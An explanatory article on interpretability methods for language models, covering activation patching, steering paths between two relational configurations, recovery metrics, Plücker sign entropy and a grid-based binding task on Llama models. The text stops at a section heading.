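# Steering language models along a path between two relational configurations

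## Hidden states, patching and paths between two prompts

Steering a language model along a path between two relational configurations is an experimental method in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A relational configuration is the pattern of which items in a text go with which others. The experimenter takes two prompts that differ in that pattern, records the model's internal states on both, moves the states of one prompt step by step toward those of the other, and checks the model's answer at each step. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) reports the most direct test, which used three sizes of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and prompts that spell out a grid of YES and NO entries.

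A smaller pair of prompts illustrates the idea. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how models keep track of links, using texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The answer is Ann. Exchanging the two foods gives "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam. Who loves pie?" The words, layout and question are the same, but the answer is now Pete. The original prompt is called clean and the altered one corrupt. These names are standard but slightly misleading, since the corrupt prompt has its own links and its own correct answer.

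Steering starts from the corrupt prompt. The experimenter leaves its text unchanged and alters only the model's hidden state. If the model then answers "Ann", even though Pete loves pie according to the prompt, the answer reflects the altered state rather than the text.

A passage can contain more than one kind of link. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, use passages in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Changing which person a city is linked to, or whether it is that person's birthplace or home, creates a new configuration of the same items.

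### Hidden states and logits

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, each hidden state has 768 numbers. The model has 12 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 240 hidden states, and an experimenter could change any of them.

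Each layer l computes an update, Fₗ(hₗ₋₁), and adds it to the hidden state it receives, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write as hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁) in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The running sum is called the residual stream. If an experimenter changes the sum at layer 5, every later layer computes its update from the changed sum. The additive structure also makes it natural to subtract, average and mix hidden states, but the model might never produce such a mixture by itself.

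Attention, one part of each layer, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. The hidden states for the two example prompts are therefore identical through "Pete loves". From the next token on, "jam" in one prompt and "pie" in the other, the states can differ even at words the prompts share, such as "Ann". The states can represent the link between Ann and her food only from the second clause onward, because Ann isn't mentioned before then.

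At the last token, the model converts the final hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because these probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, a useful measure is the logit gap, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupt answer, here Ann minus Pete. A gap of g means that the model gives "Ann" e^g times the probability of "Pete", so the two are equally likely when the gap is zero.

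### Patching

Patching means replacing chosen hidden states during a run and letting the rest of the computation continue. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its states, then runs it on the corrupt prompt and notes the output. The third run uses the corrupt prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the states at selected places with the stored clean ones. In the paper's example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupt prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If the patched run gives "Paris" and the plain corrupt run does not, the clean states that were patched in carry information that matters for the answer.

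The choice of prompts determines what a patch can reveal. Features that the two prompts share, such as the language and the form of the question, stay constant when activations are swapped. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with one prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and another about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that process which leader is named, but misses those that represent only that the answer should be a country.

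Some researchers instead make the corrupt prompt by adding random noise to the clean one. When Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high. They also found tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. Two prompts that differ only in how the same items are linked avoid this problem, since both are ordinary text.

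Copying clean states into the corrupt run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the clean answer, while the reverse patch tests whether they are necessary. If an answer requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still corrupt, but corrupting A alone destroys it. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a state late in the network already contains the results of earlier computation, so a successful patch there does not show where the model computed the link.

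Patching both food words before the first layer gives the model the clean prompt, so the result shows only that the model can do the task. At a higher layer, other tokens already carry information from the corrupt text, and the patch does not change them. The clean answer then returns only if later layers still depend on the patched positions. Patching the words that differ at an early layer is fairly close to replacing them in the prompt. This matters for the grid task, where Kobrosly patches YES and NO tokens at layer 5.

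### From a swap to a path

A single swap compares two states and leaves the space between them unexplored. A steering path fills in that space with a series of states, each of which the experimenter patches in and tests. The simplest path is a straight line:

h(α) = (1 − α)h₀ + αh₁

Here h₀ is the corrupt hidden state at some token and layer, h₁ is the clean state at the same place, and α is the path fraction, from 0 to 1. If states had only two numbers, with h₀ = (2, 0) and h₁ = (0, 4), the state a quarter of the way along would be (1.5, 1) and the midpoint (1, 2). When the patch covers several tokens, each token's state moves along its own line by the same fraction. Kobrosly tests 21 fractions, in steps of 0.05.

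The path can be curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) defines a steering path as any curve between two states. It compares steering along straight lines with manifold steering, which follows curves fitted to states the model produces naturally. At α = 1, every path that ends on h₁ amounts to the same ordinary swap, so two such paths can differ only before that point.

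The straight line h₀ + α(h₁ − h₀) closely resembles a more common technique, adding a fixed steering vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtract a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love", multiply the result by a coefficient, and add it during a run on an unrelated prompt. This changed a continuation of "I hate you because" from insult to affection. Such a vector has no set endpoint. The experimenter adds the same one to every prompt, wherever that prompt's states lie, and has to find a workable coefficient by trial. A path between paired prompts uses a separate difference for each pair and each token, and it ends at a state the model produced.

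This matters more for links than for sentiment. "Love" is always the positive end of its pair, so differences from many prompts can share a direction. Two ways of linking the same items have no positive end, and swapping the clean and corrupt labels changes the sign of the difference. If the labels are arbitrary, averaging over many pairs will tend to cancel the difference the experimenter wanted to capture. Agreement between the differences also matters for behaviours that do have a positive end. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined averaged vectors on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, and found steering more reliable where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. On some inputs, a fixed vector has no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

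Steering by differences is older than large language models. Turner and colleagues trace it to arithmetic on word vectors in 2013 and to image generators in which a shift along one direction produced a smile. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) optimised vectors to make GPT-2 produce chosen sentences. They changed sentiment by adding the difference between two averages of these vectors, and also got meaningful text by interpolating between vectors. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts and no optimisation. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs, which gave a more robust vector, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026). *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists later variants that do more than add a vector, for instance by transforming a state while preserving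 its magnitude. The work closest to the paired prompts here is by Lucchetti and Guha, as described by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) in *Steering*. It uses pairs of programs with the same meaning, where one version leads a code model to mispredict a type, and steers the model back with the averaged differences between versions.

### Measuring how far the answer has moved

Logit gaps vary in size from prompt to prompt, so researchers rescale them. Behaviour recovery is the share of the distance from the corrupt gap to the clean gap that a patch restores:

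behaviour recovery = (patched gap − corrupt gap) / (clean gap − corrupt gap)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full clean gap. The value can fall below 0 if a patch pushes the wrong way, or rise above 1 if it overshoots. Zhang and Nanda use the same normalisation, which they take from Wang and colleagues.

Suppose the gap is +8 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupt one, and a patch raises it from −6 to +1. Recovery is (1 + 6) / (8 + 6) = 7/14 = 0.5. The answer has already flipped, because the gap crosses zero at a recovery of 6/14, or about 0.43.

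| State of the run | Logit gap | Behaviour recovery | Odds between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt prompt, no patch | −6 | 0 | about 403 to 1 for Pete |
| Crossing point | 0 | 0.43 | even |
| Patched run | +1 | 0.5 | about 2.7 to 1 for Ann |
| Clean prompt | +8 | 1 | about 2,981 to 1 for Ann |

The crossing point depends on the pair. With a clean gap of +2 and a corrupt gap of −12, it would be at a recovery of 0.86, so a recovery of 0.5 would leave the corrupt answer well ahead. Recovery also differs from the path fraction. A state halfway along the path can yield a recovery of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on how later layers respond to it.

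Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit gap to accuracy because accuracy doesn't change until the answer flips, and then changes all at once. Probability also distorts the effect of a patch, but less severely. If Ann and Pete are the only candidates, raising the gap from −6 to −4 adds less than two percentage points to Ann's probability, while raising it from −1 to +1 adds 46. A recovery score computed from these probabilities, the form van Duijn and colleagues give, would be 0.73 for the patch in the table instead of 0.5.

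The gap can rise because the clean answer's logit rose or because the corrupt answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model will tend to level the scores. In the example, levelling moves the gap from −6 to about 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.43 even though no information about the clean links has been restored. So it is worth checking the two logits separately, and checking whether a third answer has overtaken both. The formula also becomes unstable when the model cannot do the task even without a patch. If the clean gap is +0.2 and the corrupt gap −0.1, a stray shift of 0.3 counts as full recovery.

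### What it means for the answer to follow

The weakest claim is that the model gives the clean answer at the endpoint, where the clean states are fully patched in. Like an ordinary swap, this shows that the patched states are sufficient to change the answer. It does not show how the model behaves at the fractions in between.

A stronger claim is that the answer and the internal geometry change together along the path. Testing this also requires measuring geometry recovery, the share of the clean arrangement of hidden states that reappears at a later layer. Kobrosly multiplies answer recovery by geometry recovery at each path fraction. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25; if answer recovery is 0.9 and geometry recovery is 0.1, the product is 0.09. A low product can mean that the answer changed through a mechanism the geometry measure misses, or that the geometry changed but the answer did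 not depend on it. A high product is only a correlation between two effects of the same patch and does not prove that the measured geometry produced the answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues use days of the week to test whether intermediate states give meaningful intermediate answers. As they move a state from Monday to Thursday along a fitted curve, the model's preferred answer passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. On a straight line, probability tends to jump between days that are not neighbours. Both routes can arrive at Thursday, so reaching the endpoint does not show that the states along the way are meaningful.

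The question hardly arises for Ann and Pete, because no person lies between them and a shrinking gap only means that the model is less confident. It matters when a prompt contains many links. With eight people and eight foods, for example, a text can have four links changed and four unchanged, and each such text has its own correct answers. A straight path may not pass through the states for these texts, since at α = 0.5 it has moved every link halfway.

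## Measuring relational structure without intervening

Researchers can look for relational structure in hidden states before changing them. If tokens linked by one relation form a characteristic arrangement, a statistic computed from the recorded states should differ between those tokens and tokens drawn from several relations. Kobrosly designed such a statistic, Plücker sign entropy, and applied it to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It is named after Plücker coordinates, a classical way of describing a subspace using determinants.

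In the text "Ann lent Ben the atlas. Cara lent Dan the kettle. Eve lent Finn the ladder.", each statement links a lender, a borrower and an object, so the relation has arity three (it links three items). A true tuple takes all its tokens from one statement, as in (Ann, Ben, atlas). A scrambled tuple has the same roles but fills them from different statements, as in (Cara, Ben, ladder). The test is whether true tuples are more similar to each other in their geometry than scrambled tuples are.

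### From hidden states to signs

The calculation starts with the hidden states of all n tokens in a prompt at one layer. Kobrosly multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it from thousands of numbers to 64. Random projections like this roughly preserve distances and angles.

The next step is a singular value decomposition of the resulting n × 64 table, X = UΣVᵀ, which finds the directions that account for most of the table, in order of importance. The first k columns of U, the left singular vectors, give each token k coordinates. The singular values in Σ, which hold the scale, are not used further. Because the decomposition uses the whole prompt, each token's coordinates also depend on all the other tokens.

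A tuple of k tokens now gives k rows of k numbers, which form a square matrix with a determinant. For two tokens, the determinant is the signed area of the parallelogram their vectors span, and for three it is a signed volume. Only the sign matters here, because it is the tuple's orientation, or handedness.

Suppose Ann has coordinates (0.3, 0.1) and the atlas has (0.1, 0.4). The determinant is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11, which is positive. With the atlas listed first, it is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.11, which is negative. Swapping any two rows of a larger matrix also flips the sign. The statistic therefore requires a fixed row order, so Kobrosly lists each tuple's tokens by role.

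The last step measures how well the signs in a set of tuples agree. If a fraction p of them are plus, their entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 0 when all the signs match and 1 when they split evenly. The decomposition leaves the sign of each column of U arbitrary, and flipping a column swaps the pluses and minuses in that prompt without changing the entropy. But a plus in one prompt has no fixed relation to a plus in another, so the statistic measures agreement within a prompt rather than a sign that all prompts share.

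### Comparing true and scrambled tuples

For a relation of arity r and tuples of k tokens, the main quantity is the difference between two entropies:

D(r,k) = H(scrambled tuples) − H(true tuples)

If 18 of 20 true tuples share a sign, their entropy is 0.469. If the scrambled tuples split evenly, their entropy is 1 and D is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. A positive D means that true tuples are oriented more consistently than scrambled ones. Kobrosly also draws random tuples from each prompt, but their entropy cancels out of D.

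The hypothesis is that D peaks when k equals r, because a three-way relation should appear most clearly in the arrangement of all three tokens. The diagonal margin, D(r,r) minus the largest D at any other k, tests this. When k is less than r, the tuples are ordered subsets of the arguments, such as lender and borrower without the object.

Kobrosly wrote 100 prompts for each arity and took 20 true and 20 scrambled tuples from each prompt. The table gives D(r,r) at the best of the six to eight layers examined in each model, with the diagonal margin in brackets.

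| Arity | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.640 (0.648) | 0.306 (0.313) | 0.114 (0.041) |
| 4 | 0.594 (0.433) | 0.473 (0.462) | 0.228 (0.165) |
| 5 | 0.826 (0.665) | 0.644 (0.459) | 0.632 (0.535) |
| 6 | 0.953 (0.825) | 0.397 (0.162) | 0.375 (0.346) |

All twelve values are positive, but they indicate very different degrees of order. If scrambled tuples split evenly, a D of 0.114 corresponds to roughly 14 of 20 true tuples sharing a sign, and a D of 0.640 corresponds to between 18 and 19. At 0.953, all 20 signs must match for nearly every prompt.

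Choosing the best layer after seeing the results would inflate D, so Kobrosly also chose layers on the even-numbered prompts and measured D on the odd-numbered ones. All twelve values stayed positive, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. The weakest result was again for the 405B model at arity 3, where D was 0.095 and was positive in 88% of the held-out prompts.

D falls as the models get larger, at every arity. This does not establish that larger models represent relations less well, because the models also differ in depth and width, and Kobrosly loaded the two larger ones in 4-bit precision. A high D also does not guarantee competence, at least on a different task. The 8B model has the strongest signature here but gets only a quarter of the clean grid prompts right.

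### Changing the wording

Prompts built from one template could produce a consistent geometry through shared wording alone. Kobrosly therefore repeated the test with several templates and two kinds of tuple. One kind contains only the arguments, while the other puts the predicate, such as "lent", before them, so the tuple has r + 1 tokens and the expected peak moves to k = r + 1.

D at the expected k was positive in all 24 combinations of model, arity and tuple type, but D did not always peak there. The 405B model had a positive margin in all eight of its combinations, from 0.043 to 0.195. The 8B model had a margin of −0.028 at arity 4 for argument-only tuples, and the 70B model had a margin of −0.005 at arity 3 for tuples that include the predicate. The 70B model's margin at arity 6 for argument-only tuples was only 0.001.

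Changing the template also changed the size of the effect. For argument-only tuples at arity 6, the 8B model's D fell from 0.953 to 0.444. The 405B model's D fell from 0.632 to 0.181 at arity 5 but rose from 0.114 to 0.320 at arity 3. Shifts this large make it hard to treat any single value of D as a property of the model.

The peak in D may also have causes other than the relation's arity. The expected k is always the largest one available (r for argument-only tuples, r + 1 when the predicate is included), so the margins would be positive if D simply grew with the number of tokens, whether or not the model represents arity. The smaller tuples also mix different role combinations, such as lender with borrower and borrower with object, which may have different signs even if each combination is perfectly consistent. This could raise the entropy of true tuples at lower k and make the full tuple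 stand out. Both objections weaken the claim that the peak matches the relation's arity, but neither undermines the positive values of D.

### Token position as an alternative explanation

Token position may also confound the positive values. The tokens of a true tuple come from one statement, so they are close together and always in the same order, while those of a scrambled tuple come from several statements and can be far apart or out of order. If hidden states carry information about position, the two sets could differ even in a model that doesn't represent who lent what to whom.

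An artificial case makes the worry concrete. Let a token at position t have the coordinates (1, t, t²), which contain nothing but its position. For tokens at positions a, b and c, the determinant is

(b − a)(c − a)(c − b)

Suppose the three statements place their arguments at positions 4, 6 and 8; 14, 16 and 18; and 24, 26 and 28. Every true tuple has a determinant of 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, so its sign is positive. A scrambled tuple with a lender at 14, a borrower at 6 and an object at 28 has a determinant of −8 × 14 × 22 = −2,464. When the three tokens come from three different statements, half of the possible orders give a positive sign and half a negative one. The signs therefore have entropy 0 for the true tuples and 1 for the scrambled ones, and D reaches its maximum of 1 even though no relational information is present.

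Real hidden states contain a positional component of roughly this kind. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the states at each position over thousands of texts and found that the averages trace a smooth, low-dimensional curve, often a spiral. On a scale from 0 to 1, the curve's relative magnitude was about 0.8 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. The confound is therefore less of a concern for Llama models, but it remains because Plücker sign entropy discards magnitude. A weak positional component could still determine the sign if it falls among the first k singular vectors.

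It is unclear how much position contributes to Kobrosly's results. Varying the template doesn't rule it out, because a relation's arguments can stay close together in every template, and Kobrosly reports no control matched for position. Prompts that interleave two relations could provide such a control, if true and scrambled tuples spanned similar distances and had their arguments in the same order equally often. If D stayed high on these prompts, position would be an unlikely explanation.

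### Why readable information may go unused

Even if position explained none of the result, D would show only that an observer can detect the relation in the hidden states. It would not show whether the model uses that arrangement to answer.

A hidden state could contain two numbers that both equal +1 when Ann is the lender and −1 when she isn't, with later layers using only the first. A probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could rely on the second number alone and be right every time. Flipping the sign of that number would make the probe wrong without changing the model's answer.

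Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements incorrectly and examined a probe that reads truth from its hidden states. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many features, they ranked features separately by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's True/False logit gap responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, even though this shifted the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared features did. Removing random features flipped 1%. The contrast was smaller when they resampled the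 data five times, with 10.5% of answers flipped by removing shared features and 5.9% by removing probe-only ones.

The same gap appears with relations between concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for facts such as "Paris is part of France". They measured how often these directions identify the right parent (here, France) from a state, and how often replacing the direction for France with the one for Germany makes the model favour Germany. For biological organisms, the directions identified the parent 75% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 80% in Qwen3 14B, but the replacement succeeded 53% of the time in the Llama model and only 12% in the Qwen model. Two models can therefore be almost equally readable and respond very differently to intervention, though these figures may not carry over to a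 grid because the models learned the facts in training rather than from a prompt.

Timing may be part of the explanation. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a research family with public training checkpoints. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps, but pushing the state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made answers worse in four and better in one. The lag between the variable becoming readable and the push having an effect didn't shrink with model size. A model has learned little by step 1,000, so the probe may be picking up differences in the prompts' wording that the hidden states carry along. Xun tested only one kind of intervention, adding a single direction at a single layer, and a broader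 change might have worked.

### Reading a hazard and correcting a missed one

The most practical test of this gap is *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated two models on 400 short patient cases. Half were written by a physician and half were real patient messages. Physicians had judged that 144 of the 400 cases contained a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of these hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through named medical concepts, flagged 51.

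A probe on Qwen's hidden states did far better, with an AUROC of 0.982. This means it scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues then tried to use this internal information to improve the model's answers. For each method, they counted how many missed hazards it corrected and how many correct detections it turned into misses.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
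|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding an averaged direction at layer 22, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding an averaged direction at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. In those rows, hazard concepts worked no better than random ones, which suggests that any disturbance of the model would have changed some answers. The 20 features had no effect, although they came from a pool of 3,695 that were statistically associated with hazards. Only the averaged directions, each the difference between mean states on detected and missed hazards, gave net gains, but at strength 1 they corrected as many cases as they spoiled. The best result left 60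 of 79 errors uncorrected.

Basu and colleagues suggest a different reason for each failure. In Steerling, 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, so the concepts may contribute little to the answer. In Qwen, later layers may compensate for a change at one layer, since the same information can exist in several places. A single direction may also capture only part of what separates a detected hazard from a missed one.

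The evidence for the 53-percentage-point gap between what the model encodes and what it does is weaker than the evidence that the corrections failed. The gap is the probe's AUROC minus Qwen's sensitivity, which are different measures. In accuracy, the probe scored 96% and Qwen 70%. The original scoring also relied on keywords such as "call your doctor" and missed advice phrased as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined parser, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 73% and the reported gap fell to 25 points. The data may also have made the probe's task easier. Of the 200 physician-written cases, 132 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source of a case would be right 80% of the time.

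These experiments also differ from steering between paired prompts because Basu and colleagues were trying to repair cases the model got wrong, and they used fixed directions rather than paired differences. When the model answers both the clean and the corrupt prompt correctly, the difference between the model's states on the two prompts already leads to different answers.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compared pushing the state along a single direction with patching the full state on one task. Models answered questions about fictional worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer the text supports at least 97% of the time in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while the models' Yes/No answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, moving the state along one readable direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage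 points. But erasing that direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs on paired commonsense questions, so the model did use it to some extent. Copying the whole last-token state from a matched commonsense question corrected 24 of 42 errors. That patch was at layer 27 of 28, where little computation remains, so it may mostly have carried over the other question's finished answer.

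## The grid task and the paths tested on it

Kobrosly built a task to test whether a model uses relational geometry when it answers. The links stated in the prompt determine the correct answer, and Kobrosly moved the model's hidden states from one set of links toward another.

### The prompts

Each prompt describes an 8-by-8 grid with rows labeled A00 to A07 and columns labeled B00 to B07. Each cell is marked YES or NO. A YES links its row to its column. The model must choose the description that fits the YES entries.

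In the clean prompt, every row links to the column with the same number, a pattern known as the identity map. In the corrupt prompt, several rows link to the same column, so some columns have more than one row and others have none. A matched pair might begin like this:

```
Clean:    A00: B00=YES B01=NO … ; A01: B00=NO  B01=YES …
Corrupt:  A00: B00=YES B01=NO … ; A01: B00=YES B01=NO  …
```

Row A01 now points to B00, as row A00 already does. Redirecting one row changes two markers, one from YES to NO and the other from NO to YES. Redirecting four of the eight rows therefore changes 8 of the 64 markers.

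The four answer options describe the clean map, the corrupt map, a grid that is all off and a grid that is all on. Both prompts mix YES and NO entries, so the last two options are easy to rule out, and the choice is effectively between the clean and corrupt maps. The model doesn't need the whole grid to choose. In the example, row A01 alone distinguishes the two maps, so a patch that restored only that row could change the answer while other rows stayed corrupt.

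Kobrosly used 32 such pairs. The corrupt map and the answer labels vary between pairs, but the clean map is always the identity. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring what a component tracks with small variations between prompts, and confirming a hypothesis with a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. The grid prompts are narrow by the standard for confirmation, because every path has the same target map.

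### One patched run

For each pair, Kobrosly runs both prompts and records the layer 5 hidden states at selected YES and NO tokens. The recorded states of one prompt form its marker cloud, a table C with one row per marker. Row i of the clean table and row i of the corrupt table belong to the same grid cell.

A path defines a cloud C(α) for each of 21 path fractions, starting from the corrupt cloud at α = 0. At each fraction, Kobrosly patches C(α) into the corrupt run at layer 5, then measures the geometry at layer 35 and the logits of the four answers at the output. The 32 prompts, 21 fractions and 19 named paths give 12,768 patched runs per model.

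The main comparisons cover only the 70B and 405B models, because the 8B model cannot do the task reliably. Both are measured at the same layer numbers, but the 70B model has 80 layers and the 405B model has 126. Layer 35 is therefore 44% of the way through the 70B model and 28% of the way through the 405B model, which makes their geometry measurements hard to compare directly.

Attention carries information forward, so a marker's state can also reflect earlier entries in the grid. A marker cloud can therefore encode more than a list of YES and NO tokens, though at layer 5 that list probably accounts for much of what it encodes.

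### Centroid and shape

Several paths depend on splitting a cloud into its centroid and its shape. The centroid is the mean of the cloud's markers, and the shape is what remains after subtracting that mean from each marker. A toy cloud of three markers in two dimensions shows the difference.

| Marker | Corrupt | Clean | Centroid-only endpoint | Shape-only endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (6, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, −1) |
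| 2 | (4, 0) | (6, 5) | (7, 2) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (0, 1) |

The corrupt centroid is (2, 1) and the clean centroid is (5, 3). Subtracting each centroid from its configuration's points leaves a corrupt shape of (−2, −1), (2, −1), (0, 2) and a clean shape of (1, −2), (1, 2), (−2, 0). The clean shape is the corrupt shape rotated by a quarter turn.

The centroid-only path adds the same vector to every marker, so the markers keep their arrangement. In this case, the vector is (3, 2) at the endpoint. The shape-only path keeps the corrupt centroid and replaces the arrangement around it. The linear path moves each marker straight toward its clean counterpart.

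Moving the centroid and the shape by the same fraction gives exactly the linear path, because the centroid difference and the shape difference add up to the whole difference. Kobrosly lists a centroid-plus-shape path as a separate method but notes that it is the same intervention as the linear path, so the 19 names cover 18 distinct paths.

The centroid-only path is interesting because it resembles ordinary steering with a fixed vector. But it averages over the markers of a single prompt, while *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) averages over 256 pairs of examples to get each steering direction.

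On this task, however, the centroid can move very little. Suppose every YES had the state (3, 0) and every NO had (0, 0). The three-column rows NO, YES, NO and YES, NO, NO would then both have the centroid (1, 0), so the centroid-only path between them would not move at all. The same holds for the full grid if every corrupt row keeps exactly one YES, since both prompts then contain 8 YES and 56 NO markers. Real hidden states also vary with context, so the two centroids will not match exactly, but the centroid-only path probably changes the states much less than the shape-only path does. If the centroid-only path fails, a larger shift of the centroid might still have worked.

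In statistics, the shape of a set of points is usually what remains after removing its position, size and rotation. Kobrosly removes only the position and keeps track of which marker has which vector. The two versions of the three-column row contain the same three vectors and count as different shapes only because the YES vector belongs to a different cell in each.

### Rotating the cloud

A linear path can change a cloud's size along the way. Halfway between the two toy shapes, the markers' root-mean-square distance from the centroid is 71% of what it is at either end. If later layers respond badly to a shrunken cloud, the linear path could misrepresent the states in between. Kobrosly therefore includes paths that rotate the cloud or its markers.

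The Procrustes path looks for the rotation R that brings the corrupt shape closest to the clean one, measured by the sum of squared distances between matching markers. Writing S for a shape, the solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

S_corruptᵀ S_clean = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

For the toy cloud, R is the quarter turn, and halfway along the path the cloud has turned by 45 degrees without shrinking. The centroid stays at its corrupt value, though a related path also moves the centroid. Because a rotation preserves every distance between markers, this path tests whether rotation alone is enough. It can reach the clean shape exactly only if the corrupt and clean shapes have the same distances between markers. They don't in the three-column row, where the second and third markers are 3 apart in the corrupt version and coincide in the clean one.

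The spherical path turns each marker's state separately. For two vectors u and v of length 1 with an angle Ω between them, *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gives the interpolation as

cos(αΩ) u + sin(αΩ) e, where e = (v − cos Ω · u) / sin Ω

The result has length 1, and its angle from u is αΩ. Halfway from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the formula gives (0.71, 0.71), while a straight line gives (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. Hidden states do not have length 1, so a method based on this formula has to set their length separately.

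Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes given only a state's direction did nearly as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its length stayed near chance. Length still affected output quality. Under strong steering, allowing a modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8. These results concern broad attributes rather than links, but they give some reason to expect that the spherical and linear paths differ more in their intermediate states than in what those states encode.

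### Moving a subspace

The Grassmann path works with the subspace that a shape spans. *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook* (Bendokat, Zimmermann and Absil, 2020) defines the Grassmann manifold as the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, so each point on it is an entire line, plane or larger subspace. Kobrosly's runs used eight-dimensional subspaces.

Moving between two subspaces starts with finding the angles that separate them, called principal angles. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles. *Canonical Variates in Wasserstein Metric Space* (2024) uses α for the fraction of the shortest route covered, which is also the fraction of each principal angle covered. For example, the halfway point between lines at 10 and 70 degrees is the line at 40 degrees. Averaging the lines' projection matrices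 entry by entry would give a matrix that does not project onto any line.

A subspace leaves out much of what defines a relation. It does not distinguish a vector from its negative or record where each marker lies. In the toy example, both shapes span the whole plane, so the distance between their subspaces is zero even though every marker has moved. Kobrosly therefore reconstructs a full marker cloud after moving the subspace, and the reconstruction has to supply the missing positions. If the Grassmann path restores the clean answer, the cause may be those positions rather than the subspace. Two of the controls, Grassmann rotation only and Grassmann basis preserve, help test this because they keep the Grassmann construction but do not put in the clean shape.

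### Changing entries one at a time

All the paths so far give markers states that are partly clean and partly corrupt. The edge-dose path instead switches a growing subset of the changed markers fully from their corrupt states to their clean ones. The resulting grid may still be odd, because each redirected row has two changed markers, and switching only one of them leaves the row with either two YES entries or none.

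The Hamming path, named after the Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two sequences differ), goes through valid maps instead. Kobrosly writes an intermediate map with some links clean and others corrupt, and patches its states into the corrupt run. These are the most natural intermediate states in the experiment because they come from text the model has processed.

Both paths move in steps. If a pair has eight changed markers, the edge-dose path has at most nine distinct clouds for 21 fractions, so many neighbouring fractions must use the same cloud. The path's recovery curve will be jagged even if the model responds smoothly to each marker.

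### Controls for size, order and place

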